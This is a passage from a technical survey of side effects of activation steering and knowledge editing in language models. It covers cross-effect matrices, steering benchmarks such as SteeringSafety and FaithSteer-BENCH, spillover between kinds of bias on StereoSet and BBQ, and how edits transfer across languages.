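*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers far more behaviours, 67 in all, ranging from showing empathy to writing tests for code. The researchers steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards each behaviour and measured how the others changed. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

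They made each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They then steered the model on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a behaviour can change only where it might appear, and requests to fix code, for example, rarely call for empathy.

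For each prompt, the model wrote four responses at each of five steering strengths, which makes 20. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each prompt $p$. Its slope, $\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$, shows how quickly the score for behaviour $j$ rises as the model is steered more strongly towards behaviour $i$. An entry in the matrix is the average slope over all $P$ prompts:

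$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$$

Some vectors can be applied much more strongly than others before the text becomes incoherent. To make the entries comparable, the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of its vector's usable range. For example, a slope of 5 over a range from −0.02 to 0.02 gives a change of 0.2 points.

Steering reliably changed 52 of the 67 intended behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. After correction for multiple comparisons, significant side effects appeared in 33% of the tested pairs of steered and other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B (about 22 per steered behaviour), 49% in Gemma-3-12B (about 32) and 50% in Qwen (about 33). The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007, so these effects don't come from simply disturbing the activations in a random direction. The table shows some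 of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered towards | Behaviour that also changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly when declining a request | Volunteering extra suggestions | +1.09 |
| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Keeping answers minimal | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security protections to code | Volunteering extra suggestions | +0.92 |
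| Using analogies | Keeping things simple for beginners | +0.89 |

Some of these changes are unsurprising, since a model that keeps its answers minimal will give fewer examples. In all three models, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, with steering tending to make answers either more elaborate or terser. This could affect who is harmed, because a vector that makes every answer terser might suit an expert but leave a beginner stuck.

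The scores are fairly consistent but not fully validated. Scores from a second judge model had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. One of the researchers also rated responses for 15 of the most important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the judge on only four of them.

### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

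A developer cannot reliably predict side effects by checking which steering vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is the same whichever vector comes first, but side effects often depend on which behaviour the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs, and for those pairs any symmetric measure must get one of the two effects wrong.

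The best version of the similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and the best version differed between models. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its effect on refusals, so a developer can't assume that a vector is safe because it looks unrelated to a safety behaviour.

Because a vector's effect also depends on what the later layers do with it, the researchers built a forecast that models this step using only the unsteered model. They collected 1,288–2,039 ordinary responses per model and recorded the activations at two layers: the one where steering would happen, and another four or five layers later. From these they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. They also trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, a simple linear model that estimates the behaviour's score from the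 later activations. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector, $Wv_i$ is what should remain of it at the later layer, and the dot product shows whether that should raise or lower behaviour $j$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives a different number, so the forecast can represent a pair whose effects on each other have opposite signs.

The researchers flagged the tenth of pairs with the largest forecast effects. The forecast got the direction right for 68%, 78% and 71% of these pairs in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% of its own flagged pairs right, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Cosine similarity can do this well because most pairs affect each other in the same direction. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking a new vector's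 side effects from most positive to most negative. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.35–0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14–0.28 for cosine similarity.

The forecast was worse at predicting the size of side effects. A developer could identify the largest ones more accurately by knowing which behaviours are generally easy to disturb, but that requires having already steered the model many times. So the forecast is better for deciding what to test first than for replacing the tests.

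Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, had more success with geometry on a different question. Duan tried to predict which of 300 features in each of four models would have consistent effects and disturb few other features. Statistics computed before steering, including how crowded a feature's direction is by similar ones, predicted this better than how often or how strongly the feature is active. The best predictor differed between models, and the results were weakest for Gemma-2-2B. The two studies are compatible, because geometry may help predict which vectors cause a lot of side effects without predicting which behaviours will change. The cross-effect study also found that the length of $Wv_i$ correlated with a vector's total side effects (rank correlation 0.51–0.79), though this was less certain for Gemma-3-4B once the researchers accounted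 for steering strength.

Another approach is to choose the change in activations so that it does as little damage as possible. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines the damage from moving an activation from $h$ to $x$ as

$$\text{damage} = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f^{\top}(x-h))^2\big]$$

Each $f$ is a meaningful direction other than the target. The method finds the $x$ that does the least damage while having the required alignment with the target direction. Because the damage is an average over directions, directions that matter mainly for a small group's requests might count for little unless the developer gave them more weight.

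### General, control and robust specificity

Measuring 67 behaviours shows how widely side effects spread, but a developer with less time has to decide which behaviours to check. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds. One of their examples is a model steered to follow a user-supplied document even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | Test in this example |
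|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Can the model still write fluently and answer general knowledge and maths questions? |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Can it still answer from memory when there is no document? |
| Robust | The same related behaviour under unusual or misleading conditions | Can it still answer from memory when the text supplied is an irrelevant distraction? |

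One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods mostly preserved general and control specificity but consistently reduced robust specificity. The steered models followed relevant documents more faithfully, but irrelevant text also misled them more often. Some studies have also found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when ordinary tests show little change.

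Accuracy that "mostly held up" can still include some fairly large losses. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU by 7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant with 500 questions per test. Another method lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by a statistically significant 29 points. A test that can miss a 7-point loss across all users has little chance of detecting a similar loss for one group that supplies a tenth of the questions.

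All three kinds could also vary between users. For example, people who ask about poorly documented places may get irrelevant search results more often. If a chatbot passes those results to the model, a loss of robust specificity would probably harm these people more than people whose searches work well.

### SteeringSafety, FaithSteer-BENCH and SteerScope

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare steering methods more broadly. In *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tested five methods on three main models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of safety-related behaviour. They steered refusals, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and measured what happened in all the other areas. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

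$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the steered area. Suppose one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two stay the same. The average change is zero, but the entanglement is about 7.1 points. Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses, and the same formula would work with groups of users in place of datasets. It also counts improvements as side effects, however, so a developer would still need to look at the individual changes.

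Reasoning was barely affected, with an average entanglement below 2% whatever the researchers steered. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring particular brands, were affected most, with losses of up to 76%. Siu and colleagues also found that steering against hallucination shifted some models' political answers to the left, by up to 28%, and others' to the right, by up to 25%, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result in another. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another, which the next section covers.

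To limit side effects, the researchers by default rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases also reduced side effects in most areas. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary prompts that steering often switched on when it shouldn't have.

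*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering methods work under varied conditions at one fixed setting. The benchmark sets the steering strength once, on separate calibration data, and keeps it the same in every test, as a developer would probably do in a product. A method must then pass three "gates": first, it must reliably produce the intended behaviour; second, it must preserve general ability; and third, it must keep working when the prompt's wording, format or language changes. The study covers six models and four methods. In a summary of eight model-method combinations on one target behaviour, none passed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third.

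These verdicts depend on where the researchers set the thresholds, and several of the models date from 2023. The third gate is still useful because it uses the worst condition instead of the average. For one method on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the probability of the intended answer averaged 97.6% of its normal value across the altered prompts but fell to 65.3% in the worst case. A developer could apply the same rule to groups of users.

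The newest of the three, SteerScope, compares steering with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Some steering methods produced the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method, but they all had larger side effects on a combined measure of language quality, ability and safety. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. The combined measure weights eleven scores equally, so a developer who cared mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

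SteerScope is also the only one of these studies that comes close to comparing side effects across user groups. For 11 of 13 methods on the smaller model, including prompting, responses lost more relevance to the request when prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than in English. A later section covers languages in detail.

### Adding user groups to the matrix

The cross-effect study pools its prompts and doesn't report results by user group. This can hide harm, because opposite effects on different groups cancel out. Suppose half the prompts come from beginners and half from experts, and a vector lowers the clarity score by 0.3 points for beginners and raises it by 0.3 for experts. The matrix entry would be zero, indicating no side effect.

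The solution is to calculate a separate entry for each user group $g$, using only that group's $P_g$ prompts:

$$M_{ijg} = \frac{1}{P_g}\sum_{p \in g}\hat{\beta}_{ijp}$$

This gives one table per group. Subtracting $M_{ij}$ from $M_{ijg}$ then shows how much a group's side effect differs from the overall one, much like the excess accuracy gap. Ideally, the prompts would cover the same tasks in each group's own words, so that a difference between groups wouldn't just reflect different tasks. Using slopes also gives some protection against a biased judge. If the judge model always scores responses to one dialect half a point lower, the slope stays the same because the penalty applies at every strength. But a judge that is worse at detecting changes in that dialect would still cause errors.

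Dividing the existing 96 prompts among the user groups would leave too few per group for reliable results. When the researchers split the prompts in half, leaving about eight per context in each half, and compared how each side effect in Gemma-3-4B differed between the six contexts, the two halves had a correlation of only 0.28. A standard formula for the reliability of longer tests suggests that about 80 prompts per context would raise this to 0.8. So 96 prompts per group might be enough if user groups differ as much as contexts do. They probably differ less, since coding and emotional support are very different tasks. If the differences were half as large, each group would need about 330 prompts.

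The published matrix gives a basis for estimating the compute required. It took roughly 128,000 responses per model (67 behaviours × 96 prompts × 20 responses). The researchers report 12–17 GPU-hours of generation and about 18 of scoring for each context, or 180–210 GPU-hours across all contexts. The table scales these figures to ten user groups.

| Test of one model | Responses | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
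| Published matrix, no user groups | about 128,000 | 180–210 |
| Full matrix, ten groups, 96 prompts each | about 1.28 million | 1,800–2,100 |
| One steering vector, ten groups, 96 prompts each | 19,200 | about 30 |
| One steering vector, ten groups, 330 prompts each | 66,000 | about 100 |

The full version would be a substantial research project, but a developer who plans to release one steering vector needs only one row of the matrix. Even with 330 prompts per group, that row takes about half as many responses as the published study. These estimates are for models with 4–12 billion weights, and a much larger model would cost more to run. They also leave out collecting suitable prompts from each group, which could easily be the most expensive part.

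The current forecast can't replace this test because its formula contains the steering vector and the probe but nothing about the prompt, so it predicts the same side effect for every user. A developer could try learning a separate $W$ and separate probes from each group's ordinary conversations, which would take perhaps 1,300–2,000 unsteered responses per group. The study didn't test this, so someone would first have to check the group forecasts against measured side effects.

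## Does reducing bias against one group worsen it for others?

Reducing one kind of bias in a model sometimes worsens its scores for other kinds. It is hard to tell how often the worse scores reflect more bias, because a common score also falls when an edit makes the model less coherent. Other scores can improve when a model stops answering.

In Anthropic's earlier steering experiments, turning up one gender-related feature raised both the gender-bias and the age-bias score. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked systematically for such links between kinds of bias. They took ten open models with 1–7 billion weights and tried to reduce gender, race, religion and profession bias, one at a time, with four techniques, for a total of 160 interventions. They scored each changed model on all four kinds of bias, which gave 640 evaluations, 160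 of the targeted bias and 480 of "spillover" onto the others.

Two of the techniques remove a direction from the activations. To find the gender direction, for example, the researchers ran a model on contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is" and extracted the main pattern in the differences. They then projected this direction out of the second-to-last layer, which they call logit steering, or out of the last five layers, which they call activation patching. The third technique, BiasEdit, trains small networks to calculate changes to the model's weights. The fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

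### StereoSet's three scores

Chand and colleagues used StereoSet, a benchmark in which each item has a context and three possible next sentences. For example, the context "My neighbor is Hispanic" has a stereotyped option (he doesn't speak English), an anti-stereotyped option (he went to college and teaches), and an unrelated option (about dogs' tails).

The coherence score (LMS) is the percentage of items for which the model finds at least one of the two relevant sentences more probable than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage for which it finds the stereotyped sentence more probable than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

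$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an edit lowers the stereotype score to 55, the combined score rises to 81. If the edit instead lowers coherence to 80, the combined score falls to 64, even though the stereotype score is still 60.

### What the interventions did

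The combined score improved significantly on the target in 20.6% of cases (33 of 160). It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the spillover evaluations (about 151 of 480). Chance alone can't explain that many declines, because tests at the usual 5% level would produce only about 12 significant declines if no intervention had any effect.

The two percentages don't show that the interventions did more harm than good, however, because one covers only gains and the other only losses. A fair comparison would also need the share of spillover evaluations that improved. The paper concludes that debiasing significantly worsened overall utility in most runs, but the 31.5% supports this only if a run counts as harmful whenever any of the other three categories got worse.

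Many interventions failed even on their target. Those aimed at profession bias lowered the combined score for profession by 3.16 points on average. Those aimed at race lowered the score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. Religion had the largest helpful and harmful spillovers, followed by gender. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and smaller models generally lost more coherence.

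The techniques differed a lot in how often they lowered the stereotype score on their target.

| Technique | What it changes | Runs that lowered the target's stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| BiasEdit | Weights in the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |
| Prompt | The instructions before the text | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | Activations in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | Activations in the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |

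Random changes to the score would lower it about half the time, and only BiasEdit clearly did better than that. BiasEdit had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items. It also had by far the widest range of results. Its three most helpful spillovers were the largest in the study, but in one of them coherence fell by more than 20%.

### Did the bias get worse, or did the models?

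The 31.5% includes cases in which a model became less coherent but no more biased, because lower coherence and greater bias both reduce the combined score. Some bias probably did shift, since many interventions that reduced stereotyping on the target increased it elsewhere when Chand and colleagues plotted stereotype scores alone. But this finding is more limited than the 31.5% seems to suggest.

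The results for religion are the least reliable because StereoSet has only 78 items about religion, compared with 976 about race, 827 about profession and 242 about gender. For a model with a coherence score of 90, switching one religion item from anti-stereotype to stereotype can lower the combined score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for a race item. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion had the most extreme results because models entangle it with other concepts, but they acknowledge that the small number of items could also explain this.

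Researchers also dispute whether StereoSet's items measure harmful bias. In one item, a friend comes from Norway, the "stereotype" is that it is cold there, and the "anti-stereotype" is that it has many beaches. A model's preference for the first sentence may reflect only facts about the climate. Chand and colleagues cite critics who found spelling and grammar errors as well as harmless associations like this one, and they note that the stereotypes reflect modern English-speaking cultures.

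The poor results on target may be due more to how the researchers applied the techniques than to steering in general. They removed each direction at full strength near the end of the network in every model. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) instead used separate validation questions to choose the layer and strength for Mistral 7B, and steered in the middle of the network. Accuracy on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes that Anthropic used, rose for all eight kinds of bias they targeted, by 12.8 points on average, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.9 points. On StereoSet, the combined score rose from 58.2 to 62.5 for gender and from 65.9 to 68.9 for race, but fell from 87.6 to 83.5 for religion. They didn't test whether a vector for one kind of bias affected the others.

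Tuning may not be the whole explanation, though. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods were largely ineffective on StereoSet with Llama 3.1 and worsened bias in some categories. Prompts may also be at a particular disadvantage on this benchmark. Siddique and colleagues suggest that text mentioning bias is more likely to come before a biased sentence than an unbiased one, so a prompt against stereotypes could make the stereotyped sentence more probable.

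StereoSet's categories are also too broad to show which people an edit harms. The religion score pools all religions, so a fall in stereotyping about Christians could cancel a rise in stereotyping about Muslims. A researcher would have to score each religion or ethnic group separately, and 78 items are far too few for that.

A stereotype score also does not measure how well a model serves its users. It can be a poor predictor even of discrimination against subject groups. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues reduced bias in language models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks, but this did little to reduce the resulting classifiers' discriminatory behaviour.

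### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

A bias score can improve even when the edit leaves stereotyped outputs unchanged. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in summary scores.

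Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer 40% of the time, an anti-stereotyped answer 30% of the time and an unrelated answer 30% of the time. One edit reduces stereotyped answers to 30% and raises anti-stereotyped ones to 40%. Another leaves stereotyped answers at 40%, cuts unrelated ones to 10% and raises anti-stereotyped ones to 50%. A score that ignores unrelated answers and measures the stereotyped share of the rest falls from 57% to 43% with the first edit and to 44% with the second. The edits look almost equally good by this score, but people would see just as many stereotyped answers after the second edit as before it.

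Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that a vector meant to change one behaviour also affects others. This hypothesis matters for deployed chatbots because nearly all are fine-tuned.

A newer study shows in detail how a model can lower its bias score by answering less. In half of BBQ's questions, the text doesn't settle who did something, and the right answer is "unknown". In the other half, it does. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out that the published bias score for the ambiguous half is a product:

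$$s = c\,(2p - 1)$$

Here $c$ is the share of questions for which the model names somebody, and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If $c$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.7, the score is 0.36. If steering halves $c$ without changing $p$, the score falls to 0.18, even though the model's answers are just as likely to fit the stereotype when it names somebody.

One experiment steered Qwen2.5-7B by projecting out a bias direction. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, but the score on questions with a clear answer fell in only 8 and rose for age and religion. In a further test of six categories, the model switched to "unknown" on 20.8% of the questions with a clear answer. For religion, it switched on 83.2% of them, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. An evaluation that used only ambiguous questions would have recorded an improvement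 for religion and missed this loss of accuracy.

Li and colleagues describe this set-up as a stress test, and it isn't typical. In 17% of the 99 configurations, the change in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the change in score. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering lowered the bias score for clear questions in all six categories tested, with little change in how often the model answered. Similar steering changed coherence on StereoSet by at most 1.6 points in four models, but StereoSet has no "unknown" option, so it can't detect this kind of harm.

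### Knowledge edits against stereotypes

Knowledge-editing methods can also target stereotypes, and single edits of this kind seem to do little damage to a model's general knowledge. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven editing methods on Llama 2 7B. They used pairs of StereoSet sentences in which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence, and edited the model to prefer the other. Edits with ROME succeeded 95.8% of the time and left 97.4% of answers to unrelated factual prompts unchanged. For MEMIT, the figures were 94.2% and 98.8%.

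The edits succeeded mostly by teaching the model to favour one specific wording. When the researchers rephrased the less stereotyped sentence, the edited model preferred all of the rephrased versions to the stereotyped ones in at most 6.2% of cases.

Long runs of edits did much more damage. Performance on the unrelated prompts dropped significantly after more than 32 edits with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. After all 929 edits, those three methods and ordinary fine-tuning had each reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice reasoning test, from 69% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes kept accuracy at 68.6% but hardly reduced bias.

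The same four methods also appeared to reduce bias on CrowS-Pairs, another test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The score fell from 66.9 to between 42 and 53, where 50 is ideal. But a model that chooses at random also scores 50. Since these models were guessing on WinoGrande, some of the apparent improvement may have come from their loss of ability. A developer can't interpret a stereotype score near 50 without checking that the model still works.

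Edits against one kind of bias also appeared to reduce others. After ROME edits about race, for example, the model switched to the less stereotyped sentence in about 34% of the gender pairs. This isn't good evidence against harmful spillover, because Yan and colleagues included only pairs for which the original model preferred the stereotype, and those pairs could only improve or stay the same. A test for harm would also need pairs for which the original model didn't prefer the stereotype.

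### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the change and the choice of score. One edit to one sentence changes little, so it makes sense that the model keeps its general knowledge. Making hundreds of edits, or removing a direction from every response, can affect far more. StereoSet's combined score then counts lost coherence as lost fairness, while BBQ's score on ambiguous questions can count a refusal to answer as a gain in fairness.

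Real links between kinds of bias probably play a part too, but they don't always make other biases worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7–8 billion weights to reduce gender bias. Overall accuracy on BBQ improved for most categories. But on ambiguous questions, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models, and there were also losses for sexual orientation and disability. An error on an ambiguous question means the model named somebody without evidence, the opposite of the failure Li and colleagues found.

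Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, report spillover in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned small, older models such as BERT against gender and race bias, and scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance also improved. Fine-tuning is a broader change than a targeted edit, so neither study shows what an edit would do, but together they suggest that the direction of spillover depends on the model, the method and the test.

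Chand and colleagues explain spillover by arguing that models store concepts such as race and religion in overlapping ways. That is plausible, but overlap is only a rough guide to harm. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusals and flattery, rather than social bias, in models with up to 70 billion weights. They found that overlap helped show which behaviours could affect each other but didn't reliably predict how strongly. Some evidence also suggests that models can keep attributes fairly separate. *GGSS* (2026) reports that steering four image-and-text models against gender or race bias left them able to recognise the other attribute, though a model that recognises an attribute can still treat people unfairly.

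A developer therefore has to test whether an edit against one bias harms other groups. The test should cover every group, including those the edit wasn't meant to affect, and should include both questions where the right answer is to name someone and questions where it is "unknown". For each group, the developer should report how often the model answers, how often it is right and how often its errors fit a stereotype. The first two figures would have revealed the problem in the religion example from Qwen2.5-7B.

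## Do edits and steering affect speakers of other languages and dialects differently?

Edits and steering can both affect speakers of one language more than speakers of another. A correction made in English may not change the model's answer in German, so German speakers still get the outdated one. An edit may also cause wrong answers in a language where the model was right before. Researchers have compared effects across languages more than across other groupings of users, probably because every prompt shows which language the user is writing in.

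The accuracy measures from earlier capture these two harms differently. Suppose a developer corrects 100 outdated facts in English. The model gave none of the new answers before the edit, and now gives 93 of them in English and 34 in German. No German answer got worse, so there are no negative flips, and the German group accuracy gap is −34 points, which is a gain. But if both languages have the same number of questions, the overall gap is −63.5 points, so German has an excess accuracy gap of 29.5 points. On the edited facts, the excess gap shows a missing benefit. To find damage, the developer has to look at each language's accuracy gap on all the other facts.

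### How far does an English edit reach?

Those numbers are close to real ones. Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, took about 550 edits each from zsRE and CounterFact, translated them into seven languages and tested them on models with 7 billion weights. On zsRE, ROME edits made to Mistral in English had a success rate of 92.9% when tested in English and 34.4% when tested in German. The table shows this result and the result of making the edit in the tested language instead.

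| Tested language | Edited in English | Edited in the tested language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 93 |
| German | 34 | 51 |
| French | 36 | 52 |
| Italian | 31 | 58 |
| Spanish | 39 | 49 |

The last column shows that poor transfer explains only part of the gap. English is 58.5 points ahead of German after an English edit, and 41.6 of those points remain when the edit is in German. On CounterFact, poor transfer explains more of the gap, about two thirds. Success there was 99% for English, compared with 50% for German after English edits and 83% after German ones. Repeating every edit in German would therefore help German speakers, but it wouldn't necessarily work as well for them as English edits do for English speakers.

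Some of the gap may also come from the test. Banerjee and colleagues used Google Translate, and in the main scores an answer is right only if it contains the expected wording, so awkward translations probably lowered the scores for languages other than English.

Tamil and Kannada did much worse. Banerjee and colleagues tested each in a model adapted to that language. Edits made in English succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with up to 48% for edits made in Tamil and up to 21% for edits made in Kannada.

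*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to confine each edit to directions the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. After English edits to CounterFact facts, the success rate was 97% in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

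The lower figures may overstate how well the method works. An edit counts as successful here if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the model had barely learned the old fact in Urdu, an edit could pass this test about half the time by chance, so 54% might mean almost no transfer. English also doesn't always have the highest success rate. With ROME, success on the same dataset was 73% in German and 51% in English.

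### Why edits stop short

ROME's formula helps explain why an English edit has so little effect in Hindi. The edit shifts the output for the English key, $k_{\text{en}}$, by a vector $r_{\text{en}}$. A Hindi question about the same subject produces a different key, $k_{\text{hi}}$, and its output shifts by only $\alpha\, r_{\text{en}}$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{k_{\text{en}}^T C^{-1} k_{\text{hi}}}{k_{\text{en}}^T C^{-1} k_{\text{en}}}$$

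The Hindi question gets the whole shift if $\alpha$ is 1 and none of it if $\alpha$ is 0. Verma and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

A stronger edit wouldn't solve the problem, because the shift also has to point the right way. Let $r_{\text{hi}}$ be the shift that would produce the new answer in Hindi. Verma and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

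$$\frac{\lVert r_{\text{hi}} - \alpha\, r_{\text{en}} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\gamma\, r_{\text{en}}$ is the part of the Hindi shift that lies along the English one, and $r_{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to it. An English edit can push only along $r_{\text{en}}$, so making it stronger cannot produce $r_{\perp}$. The missing $r_{\perp}$ was the main obstacle to transfer. When the researchers trained the model to represent the languages more similarly, $\alpha$ rose substantially, but transfer improved only partly and general performance fell somewhat.

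If English keys have little in common with Hindi keys, an English edit should change few Hindi answers, including correct ones. So the languages that benefit least from English edits may also be harmed least by them.

This protection may be weaker when a developer inserts many facts at once. With MEMIT, each Hindi or Urdu question triggered some of the shifts meant for other facts. Combined, these unintended overlaps were 8–20 times as large as the intended overlap, compared with 4–5 times for German. The ratio is high partly because the intended overlap is so small, so it doesn't show that Hindi answers suffer more damage than German ones.

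### Which language does an edit damage?

Beniwal, Nandagopan D and Singh (2024) provide the best direct evidence on damage in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*. They fine-tuned small models to judge whether a statement was true, used methods such as MEND to flip the verdict on about 1,200 statements, and measured how often the verdicts on unrelated statements stayed the same. The table gives this specificity score as a percentage for one of the models, mBERT, after edits to its last four layers.

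| Fine-tuned in | Edited in | English statements | Hindi statements | Gujarati statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| English | Hindi | 99.4 | 79.6 | 88.3 |
| English | Gujarati | 99.5 | 90.5 | 69.3 |
| Hindi | English | 71.9 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 96.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | Gujarati | 96.6 | 99.8 | 94.5 |

In the model fine-tuned in English, a Gujarati edit changed about 31% of the unrelated Gujarati verdicts, 9% of the Hindi ones and almost none of the English ones. In the model fine-tuned in Hindi, English edits did the most damage, and that damage was to English verdicts. So damage mostly fell on the edited language unless the model had been fine-tuned in that language, and English has no special protection of its own.

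If this holds for large commercial models, which learn mostly from English text, a developer who edits only in English may leave Gujarati speakers with outdated answers, but editing in Gujarati may damage the model's other answers in that language. mBERT is a small, old model, though, and the task had only two possible answers, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the losses in a modern chatbot.

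*CLM-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also found that damage followed the language of the edit. The following results are for Mistral-7B with AlphaEdit, in percent.

| Edited in | New answer given, Chinese | New answer given, English | Specificity, Chinese | Specificity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.3 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 80.0 |
| English | 34.0 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 44.1 |

Each language had lower specificity after edits in that language. A developer who edited in Chinese but tested specificity only in English would have seen 80% and missed the 15% in Chinese. However, the Chinese edits hardly worked even in Chinese, so developers would probably not release them. Other editing methods might also do less damage.

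Banerjee and colleagues found much smaller differences with ROME. Mistral's specificity on English CounterFact questions was 33% after English edits and 35–37% after edits in the other four European languages. On French and Italian questions, specificity was not consistently higher or lower when the edit was in the same language as the question. Scores outside English were about 20–28%, but that doesn't show that the edits caused damage, because the unedited model may have got many of those questions wrong too.

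### When edits in different languages interfere

Because English edits reach some languages poorly, a developer may edit in every language, but those edits can interfere with one another. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied this interference in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* by making 400 edits in each of six languages (English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese) to a single model, in batches of 100.

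Their method, LangEdit, tries to make each new batch invisible to the earlier ones. Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the keys of all earlier edits, and let $\Delta W$ be the change that the new batch calls for. The earlier answers stay the same if the change has no effect on those keys. LangEdit achieves this with a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $PK = 0$:

$$(W + \Delta W P)K = WK$$

$P$ keeps the directions that the earlier keys don't use, which are called the "null space" of those keys. If the Chinese keys have some component in these directions, the model can still learn the Chinese facts without changing the English ones. AlphaEdit also uses a projection but calculates $P$ once, from the model's original knowledge, whereas LangEdit recalculates it after every batch.

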